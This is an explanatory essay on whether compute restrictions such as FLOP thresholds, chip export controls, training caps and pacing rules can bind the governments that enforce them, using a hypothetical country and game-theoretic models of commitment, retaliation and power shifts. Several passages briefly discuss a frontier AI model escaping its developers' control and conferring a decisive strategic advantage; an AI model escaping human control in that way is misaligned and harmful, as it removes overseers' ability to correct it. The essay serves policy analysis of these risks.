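# Can compute restrictions credibly bind the governments that enforce them?

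## What are compute restrictions, and what would it mean for them to bind a government?

A compute restriction is any rule that limits, conditions or tracks access to the computing power ("compute") used to train or run artificial intelligence. Compute comes mainly from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. The United States restricts which countries may buy the best of these chips. The European Union attaches safety duties to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Researchers have proposed far stricter rules, up to an international ban on large training runs.

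In nearly all these schemes, a government administers the rule and punishes breaches. But governments also want compute for themselves, because their armed forces, intelligence agencies and contractors have uses for advanced AI. A limit that suits a government this year may hinder it in three years. Compute restrictions therefore raise the question of whether anything can make the government, as well as the companies, keep to the rule.

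### Why chips are easier to govern than software

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made what is now the standard case for regulating compute. Anyone with a copy of a dataset or an algorithm can share it for almost nothing, whereas a chip is a physical object that can do only a limited amount of work at once.

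They credit compute with four useful properties. It is detectable: Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s (a data-centre chip from the American firm Nvidia), and by their arithmetic those chips draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up how fast each one runs. And its supply chain is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. A stage with so few suppliers is a chokepoint, because those who control it can cut off everyone downstream.

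Large computing facilities are much easier to detect than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but identified the buildings for only 15% of them. Epoch was looking for big sites through public sources, so a government with inspectors would do better. Still, satellites may miss facilities below roughly 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, though they reliably detect larger ones.

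### What a FLOP threshold counts

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Regulators describe the size of a training run by the total FLOP it used, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed. People confuse the two even in print. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, give the EU's threshold in operations per second, which would make it a limit on a computer's speed, regardless of how it was used.

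Amazon's cluster will do for a worked example. A specification sheet, Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the chip with a shortcut called sparsity, and half that without, so about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. Assume they reach 40% of their top speed, and run them for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

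20,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

On these assumptions, the cluster passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 15 days. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in a US reporting rule that has since lapsed, would take almost five months.

In practice, a compute count depends on accounting rules. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for model providers, accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error. Developers must include the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples they discarded, but may leave out failed experiments and the training of a large "parent" model from which they distil a smaller one. Every operation counts the same regardless of numerical precision. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, so switching to 8-bit could double the count for the same 90 days. Whoever writes these rules can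 therefore change whether a training run exceeds a threshold.

A compute threshold stands in for what the finished model will be able to do, which regulators cannot measure in advance. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and a developer can estimate the compute before training starts. But training compute tracks capability only loosely. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing thresholds attach no duties to inference, the compute spent on running a model after training, even though a model that works longer on a problem can often solve harder ones. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore recommends using a threshold as a filter to decide which models deserve a closer look.

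### Why a fixed number ages

Better algorithms get the same capability out of less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks the rate of this improvement directly by finding later models that match an earlier model's capabilities with less training compute. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the slow end of that range, and in under seven months at the fast end.

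According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶.

Some critics think this makes the whole approach unworkable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) are less critical. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, they propose using a threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time, reviewing it regularly, and no longer trying to tie it to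 a fixed level of capability.

A regulator who wants to cover only the top 20 models has to raise the compute threshold if leading developers keep using more compute, while one who wants to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach has to lower it as algorithms improve. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a rule has become stricter just by seeing a government change the threshold or leave it alone.

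### The kinds of restriction

The mildest compute restriction is a reporting threshold, which requires developers to notify the government about models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and sometimes to test them, but forbids nothing. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes the American version, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, and the EU's, which also requires safety evaluations.

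Chip export controls block sales of advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to particular countries. The United States introduced its main set in October 2022.

A compute cap sets a numerical maximum for a training run, a data centre or a whole country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor it from 10²² FLOP upwards. Sixteen H100s could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week if they ran close to their 16-bit peak. The 20,000-chip cluster above would reach the 10²⁴ limit in a day and a half. Proposals of this sort usually regulate clusters too, because a developer might split a forbidden run across many small sites. Under the regime Barnett describes, states would move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory.

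Other proposals limit the pace of development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with a temporary pause. After that, the government might require companies to spend, say, 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety work that they publish. Or it might bar companies from using a model for AI research until about nine months after its training ended. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company whose capabilities research falls from 66% of its compute to 20%. Pacing can also use measures other than compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for laboratories to adopt limits based partly on "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss measured after the first stage of training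 does not capture what later reinforcement learning adds, and the limits would be the companies' own pledges.

Finally, engineers can build controls into the chips, such as a mechanism that reports a chip's location or firmware that stops the chip from working without a current licence.

### The promise to obey and the promise to keep enforcing

Suppose a country, Norland, caps training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP, sets up an office to inspect data centres, and announces that the cap applies to everybody. Norland has now made two promises. The first is to obey the cap itself, which means keeping its own agencies, armed forces and contractors within the limit. The second is to keep enforcing the cap, and not to waive, weaken or abandon it when that becomes convenient.

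In the third year, a foreign company releases a model much more capable than any in Norland. Norland's largest AI firm asks for an exemption. Ministers grant it and quietly halve the number of inspectors, which breaks Norland's promise to keep enforcing the restrictions. Norland has still kept its promise to obey them, because its army, which owns 20,000 H100s, has always stopped its training runs at 14 days, just short of the limit.

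In another version of the third year, ministers turn the firm down, fine two others for exceeding the cap, and hire more inspectors. At a classified site, the army runs its cluster for the full 90 days and trains a model at six times the limit. This time Norland still enforces the cap but no longer obeys it. The licensing office's annual report would look excellent because it would list the refusals and fines.

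How much each promise matters depends on the restriction. An export control falls on foreign buyers, so a government that applies one has little to obey but much to enforce. A cap that covers everyone requires the government both to obey it and to keep enforcing it. The promise to obey should cover contractors too, because a company that trains a model for the army is doing the state's work. Norland could also let its enforcement lapse without repealing anything. If the cap was meant to keep a certain capability out of reach, leaving it at 10²⁵ would eventually defeat that purpose, because improved algorithms need less compute to reach the same capability.

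### Who has to believe the promises

Rival states have the most obvious stake. Barnett expects states to accept prolonged restraint only if they are confident that their rivals are doing the same, so any lasting agreement needs verification. A rival that doubted Norland's promise to obey would suspect a secret military programme and probably start its own. It might also stockpile chips before the limit took effect, or refuse to let inspectors into its military data centres; Barnett lists both as dangers. A rival that doubted Norland's promise to keep enforcing the limit might comply for now but keep its chip factories and research teams ready, in case Norland stopped restricting its companies. Such calculations already shape policy. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reported that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, arguing that America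 must stay ahead of China, and that the executive who had proposed it conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might be unattainable.

A government's promises about compute restrictions also have to convince its own citizens. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. People who want a limit would have little reason to keep putting up with its drawbacks if they expected the government to drop it as soon as it became inconvenient. They could vote ministers out or press for local restrictions. If citizens doubted that the government would obey the restriction itself, they would have a different worry, about power. A government that denies advanced AI to everyone else and builds it for itself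 gains an advantage over its own public, and Sastry and colleagues count the concentration of power among the main risks of governing compute. Citizens who feared this might oppose the restriction altogether, even if they wanted AI to slow down, and some of the people working on a secret project might leak it.

Regulated firms have to hand over information about their chips and training runs, and perhaps access to the hardware. If they thought the state was running a competing programme, they would worry about where that information went. Bernabei and colleagues expect companies to resist monitoring devices on chips, and recall the FBI's demand in 2016 for access to a terrorism suspect's iPhone. Apple fought the demand, and the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court could hear the dispute. Distrustful firms would disclose as little as the law allowed, go to court, or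 move abroad.

A firm that doubted the government's promise to keep enforcing the cap might benefit. It could comply on paper, buy chips for when the cap ended, and lobby to end it sooner. A firm that trusted the promise and built its business around the cap would lose.

Evidence that satisfies one of these audiences may never reach the others. If Norland let a rival's inspectors into its army's data centre under a secret agreement, the rival might be reassured, but Norland's citizens and companies would still have only their ministers' word.

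A minister's promise can be sincere and still be weak evidence, because the minister may change their mind or lose office. A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to believe because, when the time comes, the promiser will either have an interest in keeping it or be unable to break it. Norland's army might stop at 14 days because inspectors would notice a longer run and rival states would then drop their own caps, which Norland's leaders want to preserve more than they want the model. Or it might stop because its chips need a new licence key every fortnight and another country holds the keys. In either case, a rival that distrusted Norland's ministers could still reasonably expect the army to stop.

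## Why would a government break its own compute limit?

A government can break a compute limit that its ministers sincerely wanted when they announced it, because the policy that is best to announce today may no longer be best to carry out later. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

### Houses on a flood plain

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated the problem with a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams or levees. If people believed the announcement, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be sensible. So they build there, and the government pays for army engineers to put up the levees.

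The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* uses bailouts as an example. After a flood, helping the victims is the better choice, and the public has seen governments do it before, so few people believe a minister who promises no help next time.

The officials in Kydland and Prescott's argument are not short-sighted or confused. They agree on their aims, never change them, and know exactly what their measures will do. The trouble is that people act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, those actions are in the past. An official who then picks the best policy for the situation as it stands has no reason to count the effect that expecting this policy had on them. In the two-period version of the mathematics, the official leaves out one term:

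(effect of the expected second-period policy on first-period decisions) × (effect of those decisions on welfare)

If that term is zero, the government's best choice on the day is the same as its best plan. Otherwise they differ, and the government does worse by choosing freely each time than by sticking to its plan.

Governments sometimes resist the temptation to break their own rules. Kydland and Prescott observe that hardly anyone would seriously propose cancelling the patent on an invention once it exists, even though letting everyone use the invention would then be the efficient policy.

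### The same problem with a compute cap

In the Norland example, the government has capped training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP, and AI companies are in the same position as the house builders. A company that expects ministers to give way builds a data centre far larger than any lawful training run needs. Once it is built, workers, lenders and a town's tax income depend on it, and ministers have to choose between leaving the chips underused and raising the cap. They raise it, as the company expected, and break Norland's promise to keep enforcing the cap.

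The promise to obey can also fail for a different reason. Norland adopted the cap partly so that rival states would stop training larger models too. Once they have stopped, Norland has most of what it wanted from the promise, and it might do even better if the rivals kept obeying while its own army trained a larger model. Rivals who foresee this will not stop, or will only claim to. Both sides can then end up in a race that neither wanted, even though Norland's ministers meant what they said.

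None of this makes a breach inevitable, because Norland will break its commitment only if the benefits of doing so outweigh the drawbacks at the time.

### When obeying pays

States deal with each other year after year, so a breach now can cost a government something later. Game theorists call this a repeated game. In its simplest form, a government obeys the limit if

g ≤ p·δ·ℓ / (1 − δ)

Here g is the one-off gain from a breach, compared with obeying, and p is the chance that others detect it. If they do, they retaliate, perhaps by dropping their own caps or cutting off trade, and the government loses ℓ in each period, say a year. The weight the government puts on next year compared with this one is δ. If δ is 0.9, a loss of 10 next year counts as 9 today, and the same loss a year later counts as 8.1. Adding up all the future losses gives δℓ + δ²ℓ + δ³ℓ + …, which equals δℓ/(1 − δ). The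 formula multiplies this sum by p because others retaliate only if they detect the breach.

If ℓ = 10, p = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the right side is 45, so the government obeys unless a breach would be worth more than 45. If the government is less patient, with δ = 0.6, the right side falls to 7.5. A government that could gain 20 from a breach would keep the cap in the first case and break it in the second, even though the inspectors and rivals are the same.

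The formula also assumes that others will retaliate forever, even if doing so hurts them too. If they stopped retaliating against Norland after three years, the 45 would shrink to about 12.

Both of Norland's promises fit the formula, with different values. When ministers openly grant a company an exemption, everyone knows, so p is close to 1, but the people who object may have little to retaliate with. A secret military training run might provoke much stronger retaliation if anyone found out.

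### Why AI makes a breach tempting

A government gains more from breaking a compute cap when other countries obey it. If other countries were training models with 10²⁶ FLOP, Norland's army would gain little from a run of 6 × 10²⁵. If they all kept to a cap of 10²⁵, the same run might give the army the most capable model in the world.

In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin (2026) expects governments to be more tempted to break their own compute limits as AI matters more in war. He writes of earlier agreements that "nations comply when compliance is cheap and defect when it is not". He compares AI with greenhouse gases, where governments signed climate agreements and then withdrew, quietly revised their targets, or reported compliance while their emissions rose. Limits on AI would also meet opposition from doctors, farmers, software developers and others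 who want better models, and Koonin doubts that any administration could resist them indefinitely.

The climate record is weaker evidence than it looks. Countries that missed their targets faced very little retaliation, so ℓ was close to zero from the start. Koonin grants that non-proliferation efforts slowed the spread of nuclear weapons where the United States and its allies kept up the pressure. His point about domestic opposition is harder to answer, because voters and companies will feel the costs of a cap every year, which could make a government's promise to keep enforcing it less credible.

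He also worries about detection. A data centre that trains a language model looks much like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. He overstates the case when he says AI has no distinctive physical footprint, because satellites reliably find large data centres. But Norland's military cluster looks the same from above whether the army trains one model for 90 days or stops after 14 and gives the chips other work. If inspectors could not enter the site, p might be nearer 0.1 than 0.5, and the 45 would fall to 9.

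δ also depends on how long leaders expect the agreement to last. Suppose Norland's leaders are patient, with δ = 0.9, but think there is a one-in-three chance each year that the agreement will collapse for some other reason. After a collapse, they would no longer face retaliation for an earlier breach. They therefore weight next year's retaliation by 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, which brings the right side back down to 7.5. Patient leaders who expect a cap to fail behave like impatient ones, and by breaking it they help cause the failure they expected.

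### The power shift problem

Retaliation deters a breach only if others can still retaliate afterwards. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed how a change in relative power can ruin a bargain even when neither side is mistaken about the other. Suppose a rising state promises a stronger neighbour a share of future benefits to avoid a war. Once the rising state has become strong, it can take the share back. The neighbour expects this, so it attacks while it is still stronger.

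In a simple version of Powell's model, the rising state's chance of winning a war jumps by D, and a war destroys a fraction d of whatever the two sides are fighting over. If both sides care enough about the future, the neighbour prefers to fight now whenever

D(1 − d) > d

If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the critical jump is 0.2/0.8, or 25 percentage points. An AI model that raised Norland's chance of winning from 50% to 80% in one step would exceed it. A bargain could more easily survive the same 30-point shift spread over a decade, because Powell's condition compares the savings from peace with the shift in a single period.

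*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. It asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would never use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The adversaries fear a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get one's way by every form of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The promise is hard to make credible because it has to hold in a future where the United States is far stronger than it is now, which the paper calls the power shift problem. States usually hold each other to account through repeated dealings, but this works only if the others will have chances to punish. A state with a decisive advantage might no longer care about being punished. It might also be so rich that a penalty that looks enormous today would seem trivial.

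For a compute cap, this means that ℓ shrinks towards zero after a successful breach. If others could retaliate for only one year before Norland's advantage put it out of their reach, the right side of the formula would fall from 45 to 4.5. More patience would hardly help, because even a government that cared about next year as much as this one would expect to lose only 5. Patell and Guest think the government would still lose something, since its leaders might prefer a prosperous world in which others respected them to one they had to rule by force. But they doubt this would be enough by itself to deter a breach.

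Inspections could therefore fail to deter a breach, even if they would eventually catch every one, because they might catch it too late. Rivals who discover the army's forbidden run on day 20 of 90 can still use every threat they have against Norland, but if they discover it a year later, they may be facing a much stronger state.

### The type shift problem

Governments may also break their limits because their aims change, whereas Kydland and Prescott's officials break their plan with their aims unchanged. New leaders may take office, or the old ones may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem, because game theorists use "type" to mean what a player privately wants.

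A change of president has already ended one American compute rule. President Trump rescinded the executive order in which President Biden had set a reporting threshold fifteen months earlier. Trump had never promised to keep the threshold, but anyone who had planned around it had to change their plans.

Patell and Guest work out how much doubt of this kind a rival can tolerate. Let r be the chance that a government which is restrained today turns aggressive by the time it has its advantage. The rival can start a preventive war at a cost of c, or it can trust the government and risk a loss of V if the government dominates it. It holds back only if

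r ≤ c/V

If domination would be 20 times as bad for the rival as the war, a risk of domination above 5% is enough to make it attack. If a rival doubted that a compute cap would hold, it could instead break its own cap in secret. That would be much less bad for it than a war, so the rival would need less doubt to do it. If a secret programme were a hundredth as bad as domination, the rival would start one once the risk passed 1%. Few democracies could give a rival 99% confidence about what their government will want after the next two elections.

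### Does enforcement itself concentrate power?

To enforce a strict cap, a government needs a register of chips and the right to inspect data centres. It may also want a way to switch chips off remotely. These powers would make it easier and more rewarding for the government to break the cap itself. It could cut off its competitors' compute and keep its own, which raises g in the formula. It would hold the records that might expose it, which lowers p. The companies and smaller states that depended on it for chips would be less willing to retaliate, which lowers ℓ.

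Some opponents of a worldwide pause on AI believe that any global authority strong enough to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny, which they regard as an existential catastrophe. They also fear that states inside the pause would be tempted to go to war with states outside it.

Sastry and colleagues support governing compute but share part of this concern. They warn that officials might use the controls to suppress dissent, companies might capture the regulator, and hackers might gain access to a remote off switch. Their main safeguard is to keep the rules narrow. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, so a government could police them and leave ordinary computing alone. They also discuss chips that would start a very large training run only after several parties had approved it. That would stop any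 one party from acting alone but give each a veto over an important technology.

The size of the danger depends on the restriction. An ambitious government could do far more harm with an off switch for every advanced chip than with a reporting threshold. Narrow rules are also harder to keep narrow over time. If a government lowers its cap to keep up with better algorithms, it has to regulate smaller and smaller clusters, which expands its powers. But power could also become concentrated without restrictions, since the winner of an unrestricted race might dominate everyone else. The objection is strongest against schemes in which one government holds all the controls.

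### When the government fears its own breach

The discussion so far has assumed that a government would benefit from breaking the cap. Leaders who expected to lose control of the forbidden model would instead see it as a danger to their own country. For them g would be negative, and they would obey the cap even if nobody could catch them.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model this possibility for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant fields. Each of two states either races or pauses. They put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, and a catastrophe ruins both states. A safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs C. Leave the rival out for a moment, and suppose that a state which raced would be sure to win unless disaster struck. Its expected gain would be

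0.85 − 0.15C

The expected value of racing turns negative once C exceeds about 5.7. Leaders who thought losing control would be ten times as bad as winning would be good should expect to lose 0.65 by racing.

A reckless rival can ruin even a country that pauses. In the full model, under some conditions, both states want to pause but each fears that the other will not. If the two are almost level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race. In other cases, a state with a clear lead prefers to pause while the one behind gambles on catching up. An enforcer that controls the supply of chips will probably be the one ahead, so its promise to obey the limit may be easier to believe than the promises it asks of others.

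Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls and a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures as evidence that concern is growing, but they concede that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium. Polls and letters are indirect evidence about g, because g depends on what the people in charge believe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

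Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that leaders cannot consistently expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage and ignore the danger of racing to build it. If it would bring that advantage, and if states care most about survival, then a race makes both war between great powers and loss of control more likely. This fits Powell's model, in which a rising state is most vulnerable just before it gains power. That vulnerability is less of a deterrent to a government that thinks it can finish its training run before anyone notices.

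A breach is also less attractive to a government that doubts how much it would gain. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligence, and the view of others that spies would soon wipe out any lead. If Norland were untouchable for five years and its rivals then caught up and retaliated as before, the right side of the original formula would be about 27, compared with 4.5 if the advantage were permanent. The figure is that high only for a patient government. With δ = 0.6, it would be about 0.6 for the same five-year lead.

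Rivals are uncertain too, which can work in a cap's favour. Patell and Guest note that an adversary may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States would obtain one, and whether it would use it to threaten others. For example, an adversary might put the first at 30%, the second at 50% if the first is true, and the third at 20% if both are. It would then see a 3% chance of being dominated, below the 5% that would have led it to attack. But uncertainty can also make rivals nervous. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states may disagree about which is ahead. They add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis.

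Whether a government would break its own compute limit depends on whether its leaders believe that doing so would give them an advantage they could both control and keep. If they do, g is very large, ℓ is close to zero, and no realistic improvement in inspections will deter them. If they expect the model to escape their control, they have reason to obey the limit without any threat. If they expect rivals to catch up within a few years, ordinary retaliation can still deter them, provided they care about what happens after that.

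Progress in safety research could also weaken a government's reason to keep its limit. Suppose its leaders keep a cap because they fear losing control of AI, and safety researchers then learn how to control much stronger models. The leaders would have less to fear from breaking the cap and more to gain. Their rivals would still fear domination as much as before, and would need some other reason to trust them to keep the cap.

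## What can hold a government to a rule when nobody stands above it?

A company that breaks Norland's compute cap answers to the licensing office. The office answers to ministers, who can tell it to ignore the violation. Norland could set up an inspectorate to oversee the ministers, but somebody would then have to oversee the inspectorate.

Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work on designing rules for self-interested people, devoted his prize lecture to this problem. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007) starts from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to have a wife guarded because nobody could trust the guards. If every guard needed another guard, a country would need infinitely many.

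### Closing the chain of guards

Hurwicz distinguishes the "legal game", in which people choose only among the options the rules allow, from the "true game", in which they can also choose illegal ones. Enforcement succeeds when people in the true game do better by staying within the law.

A rule is self-enforcing if everybody with the power to break it prefers to keep it, given how the others would respond. This is stricter than the test used by some economists, who regard any Nash equilibrium as self-enforcing. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour, but Hurwicz objects that economists usually leave illegal options out of the calculation. A Norlandish firm choosing between a training run at half the limit and one at the full limit is playing the legal game. In the true game, the firm could also bribe an inspector, or a minister could offer it space at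 a classified site, so the limit is self-enforcing only if the inspector and the minister also prefer to keep it.

The chain of guards can end in several ways. Hurwicz imagines three guards in a circle: the first watches the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. In a democracy, voters can complete the circle by throwing out officials who tolerate corruption. Some people in high office, whom Hurwicz calls "intervenors" and considers rare, are also honest and powerful enough to stop others from cheating. A few rules need no guard, like the spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit.

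Career ambition can lead officials to enforce a rule even if they aren't honest. In one of Hurwicz's examples, the staff of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Senior judicial officials broke up the scheme with a sting operation, which helped their careers.

The bribes also show that a circle fails if the three guards divide the treasure among themselves, because none of them then has a reason to speak up. Voters get no share, but they can punish only what they find out about. When Norland's army trains a forbidden model at a classified site, only those who already share the secret can object. Hurwicz claims only that enforcement is sometimes possible, and suggests Prohibition in the United States as a case where it was not.

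### When do the ruled resist together?

Even people who know about a breach may do nothing, because resisting alone is dangerous. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. His model has a ruler and two groups. The ruler first either respects both groups' rights or takes something from one or both of them. The groups then decide, at the same time, whether to give in or resist. The ruler needs the support of at least one group to stay in power, so he falls if both resist, but survives and keeps what he took if only one does.

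Some illustrative numbers show the difficulty. Suppose the ruler gets 2 by respecting everybody's rights, and each group then gets 8. Taking from a group costs it 6 and gives the ruler 3, with the rest going to waste. Resisting costs a group 1. If the ruler takes from B alone, the payoffs are:

| What the groups do | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both give in | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Only A resists | 5 | 7 | 2 |
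| Only B resists | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Group A has lost nothing, and whatever B does, A gets 8 by staying out and 7 by resisting. B knows this, so it gives in and keeps 2 instead of resisting alone and ending up with 1. The ruler's theft succeeds, although the two groups could have stopped it by giving up 1 each.

If the game repeats, A might help B this year if A expects to be the next victim and expects B to help only a group that has helped B. By staying out, A would save 1 now and lose 6 in every later year. A would help even if it gave next year only a fifth of the weight it gives this year.

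But the ruler can respond by sharing the proceeds with A. If A receives 2 of the 3 taken from B, A gets 10 a year, and the ruler still does slightly better than by behaving well. As long as A trusts the ruler to keep sharing, A has no reason to help B. Exploitation can therefore be as stable as restraint. A government that broke a compute cap could win support at home in the same way, for example by letting favoured companies use the forbidden model.

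The groups also have to agree that the ruler has done something wrong. Suppose the ruler takes from both. Each group gets 7 if both resist, 1 if it resists alone, and 2 if it gives in. Resisting is worthwhile if a group thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the other will join. If the ruler punishes failed rebels so harshly that a group resisting alone ends up with −3, that chance must exceed one half.

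A bright line makes the other group's reaction easier to predict. If Norland promised only to avoid "excessive" military use of compute, a citizen who thought the army had gone too far could not be sure that others agreed. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP is much clearer, though ministers could blur it by changing the rules for counting. Such a limit is what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, an obvious option that people choose because they expect everyone else to choose it. Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* extends the idea to political institutions generally, explaining their foundations as the choice of one focal equilibrium in a more basic game.

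Weingast concludes that democracy is stable only when it is in officials' own interest to respect its limits, and he applies his model to the English settlement after 1688. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) adds that a constitution must lower the stakes of politics as well as give citizens focal points. People have less reason to break the rules when they have less to lose by following them. This condition is hard for a compute cap to meet if leaders believe the forbidden AI model would bring lasting dominance.

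Magna Carta shows that written limits and named enforcers may not be enough to bind a government. In 1215 the English barons made King John accept a charter limiting royal power. Under its terms, a council of 25 barons could seize the king's castles and lands if he broke it. Within about ten weeks John had persuaded the Pope to annul the charter, and civil war followed. Later kings reissued it, including in 1225 in return for a tax. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* (Leeson and Suarez, 2016) describes the charter's success in constraining government as "eventual" and argues that a constitution must be self-enforcing to be enforced at all.

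Most attempts to hold a government to a rule fail. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) estimates that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of sixteen years, or a failure rate of about 4% a year if the risk were constant. Under the earlier formula for when obeying is worthwhile, leaders who expected their cap to collapse at that rate would be deterred only from breaches worth less than about 31, instead of 45. A compute cap would probably be more fragile than a constitution, because far fewer people would organise their lives around it.

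### Why an autocrat might want a court

Weingast's groups limit an unwilling ruler, but rulers sometimes gain from creating a body that can overthrow them. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, explains why using a hypothetical island whose ruler collects 90 a year. A challenger arrives every five years on average, and the ruler must defeat each one in battle or lose the island.

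Battles require captains. Fighting costs a captain 5, so captains will fight only if they expect an income afterwards. In Myerson's main example, each side has 30 captains and an even chance of winning. The lowest income that will persuade a captain to fight is the cost of the battle, times the sum of the discount rate (0.05) and the yearly rate of challenges (0.2), divided by the chance of winning:

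5 × (0.05 + 0.2) / 0.5 = 2.5

Paying thirty captains 2.5 each a year takes 75 of the ruler's income of 90 and leaves 15. In peacetime, expecting to keep 15 a year is worth 100 to the ruler, allowing for the chance of losing a later battle. Paying nobody and keeping all 90 until the next challenger came would be worth 360. Captains can work this out before the first battle, so they have no reason to fight for such a leader.

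The solution depends on whether the captains know how the ruler treats the others. If each captain deals with the ruler separately and never learns this, a cheated captain leaves but the rest keep serving. In Myerson's example, such a ruler cannot attract any captains against rivals who have more than about 12 captains.

If the captains meet regularly at court, they all hear when the ruler cheats one of them and refuse to fight the next challenger. This helps only a little, because the next challenger may be years away and a cheating ruler keeps everything until then. The ruler still cannot recruit anyone against a rival with more than about 16 captains.

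A strong court can depose a ruler at once for cheating the captains. Cheating is then worth nothing to the ruler instead of 360, so the captains can believe the promise of 2.5 a year. Just before battle, the leader's prospects are worth 50 with captains and nothing without them. An ambitious leader therefore has a selfish reason to set up a forum where supporters can share information and act against him.

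In a one-party state, the ruling party can constrain the leader as a court would. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach and the economist Philip Keefer argue that a well-organised ruling party lets its members learn how the leader treats other members, and act together if the leader seizes their property. This gives private investors with party ties more reason to risk their money. They find more private investment in autocracies whose ruling parties were already well established when the leader took office, and they use the argument to explain investment in China after Mao. The pattern fits their theory, but countries with older parties may also attract investors for other reasons.

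Myerson's argument shows how a government without free elections might be bound, but only to what its leader owes the courtiers who enforce the rule. His captains have no reason to depose a ruler for robbing the islanders. Similarly, a party's central committee would have no reason to punish a secret training run unless its members wanted the compute cap to hold. They might want that if they feared that they would lose control of AI or that the model would let the leader rule without them.

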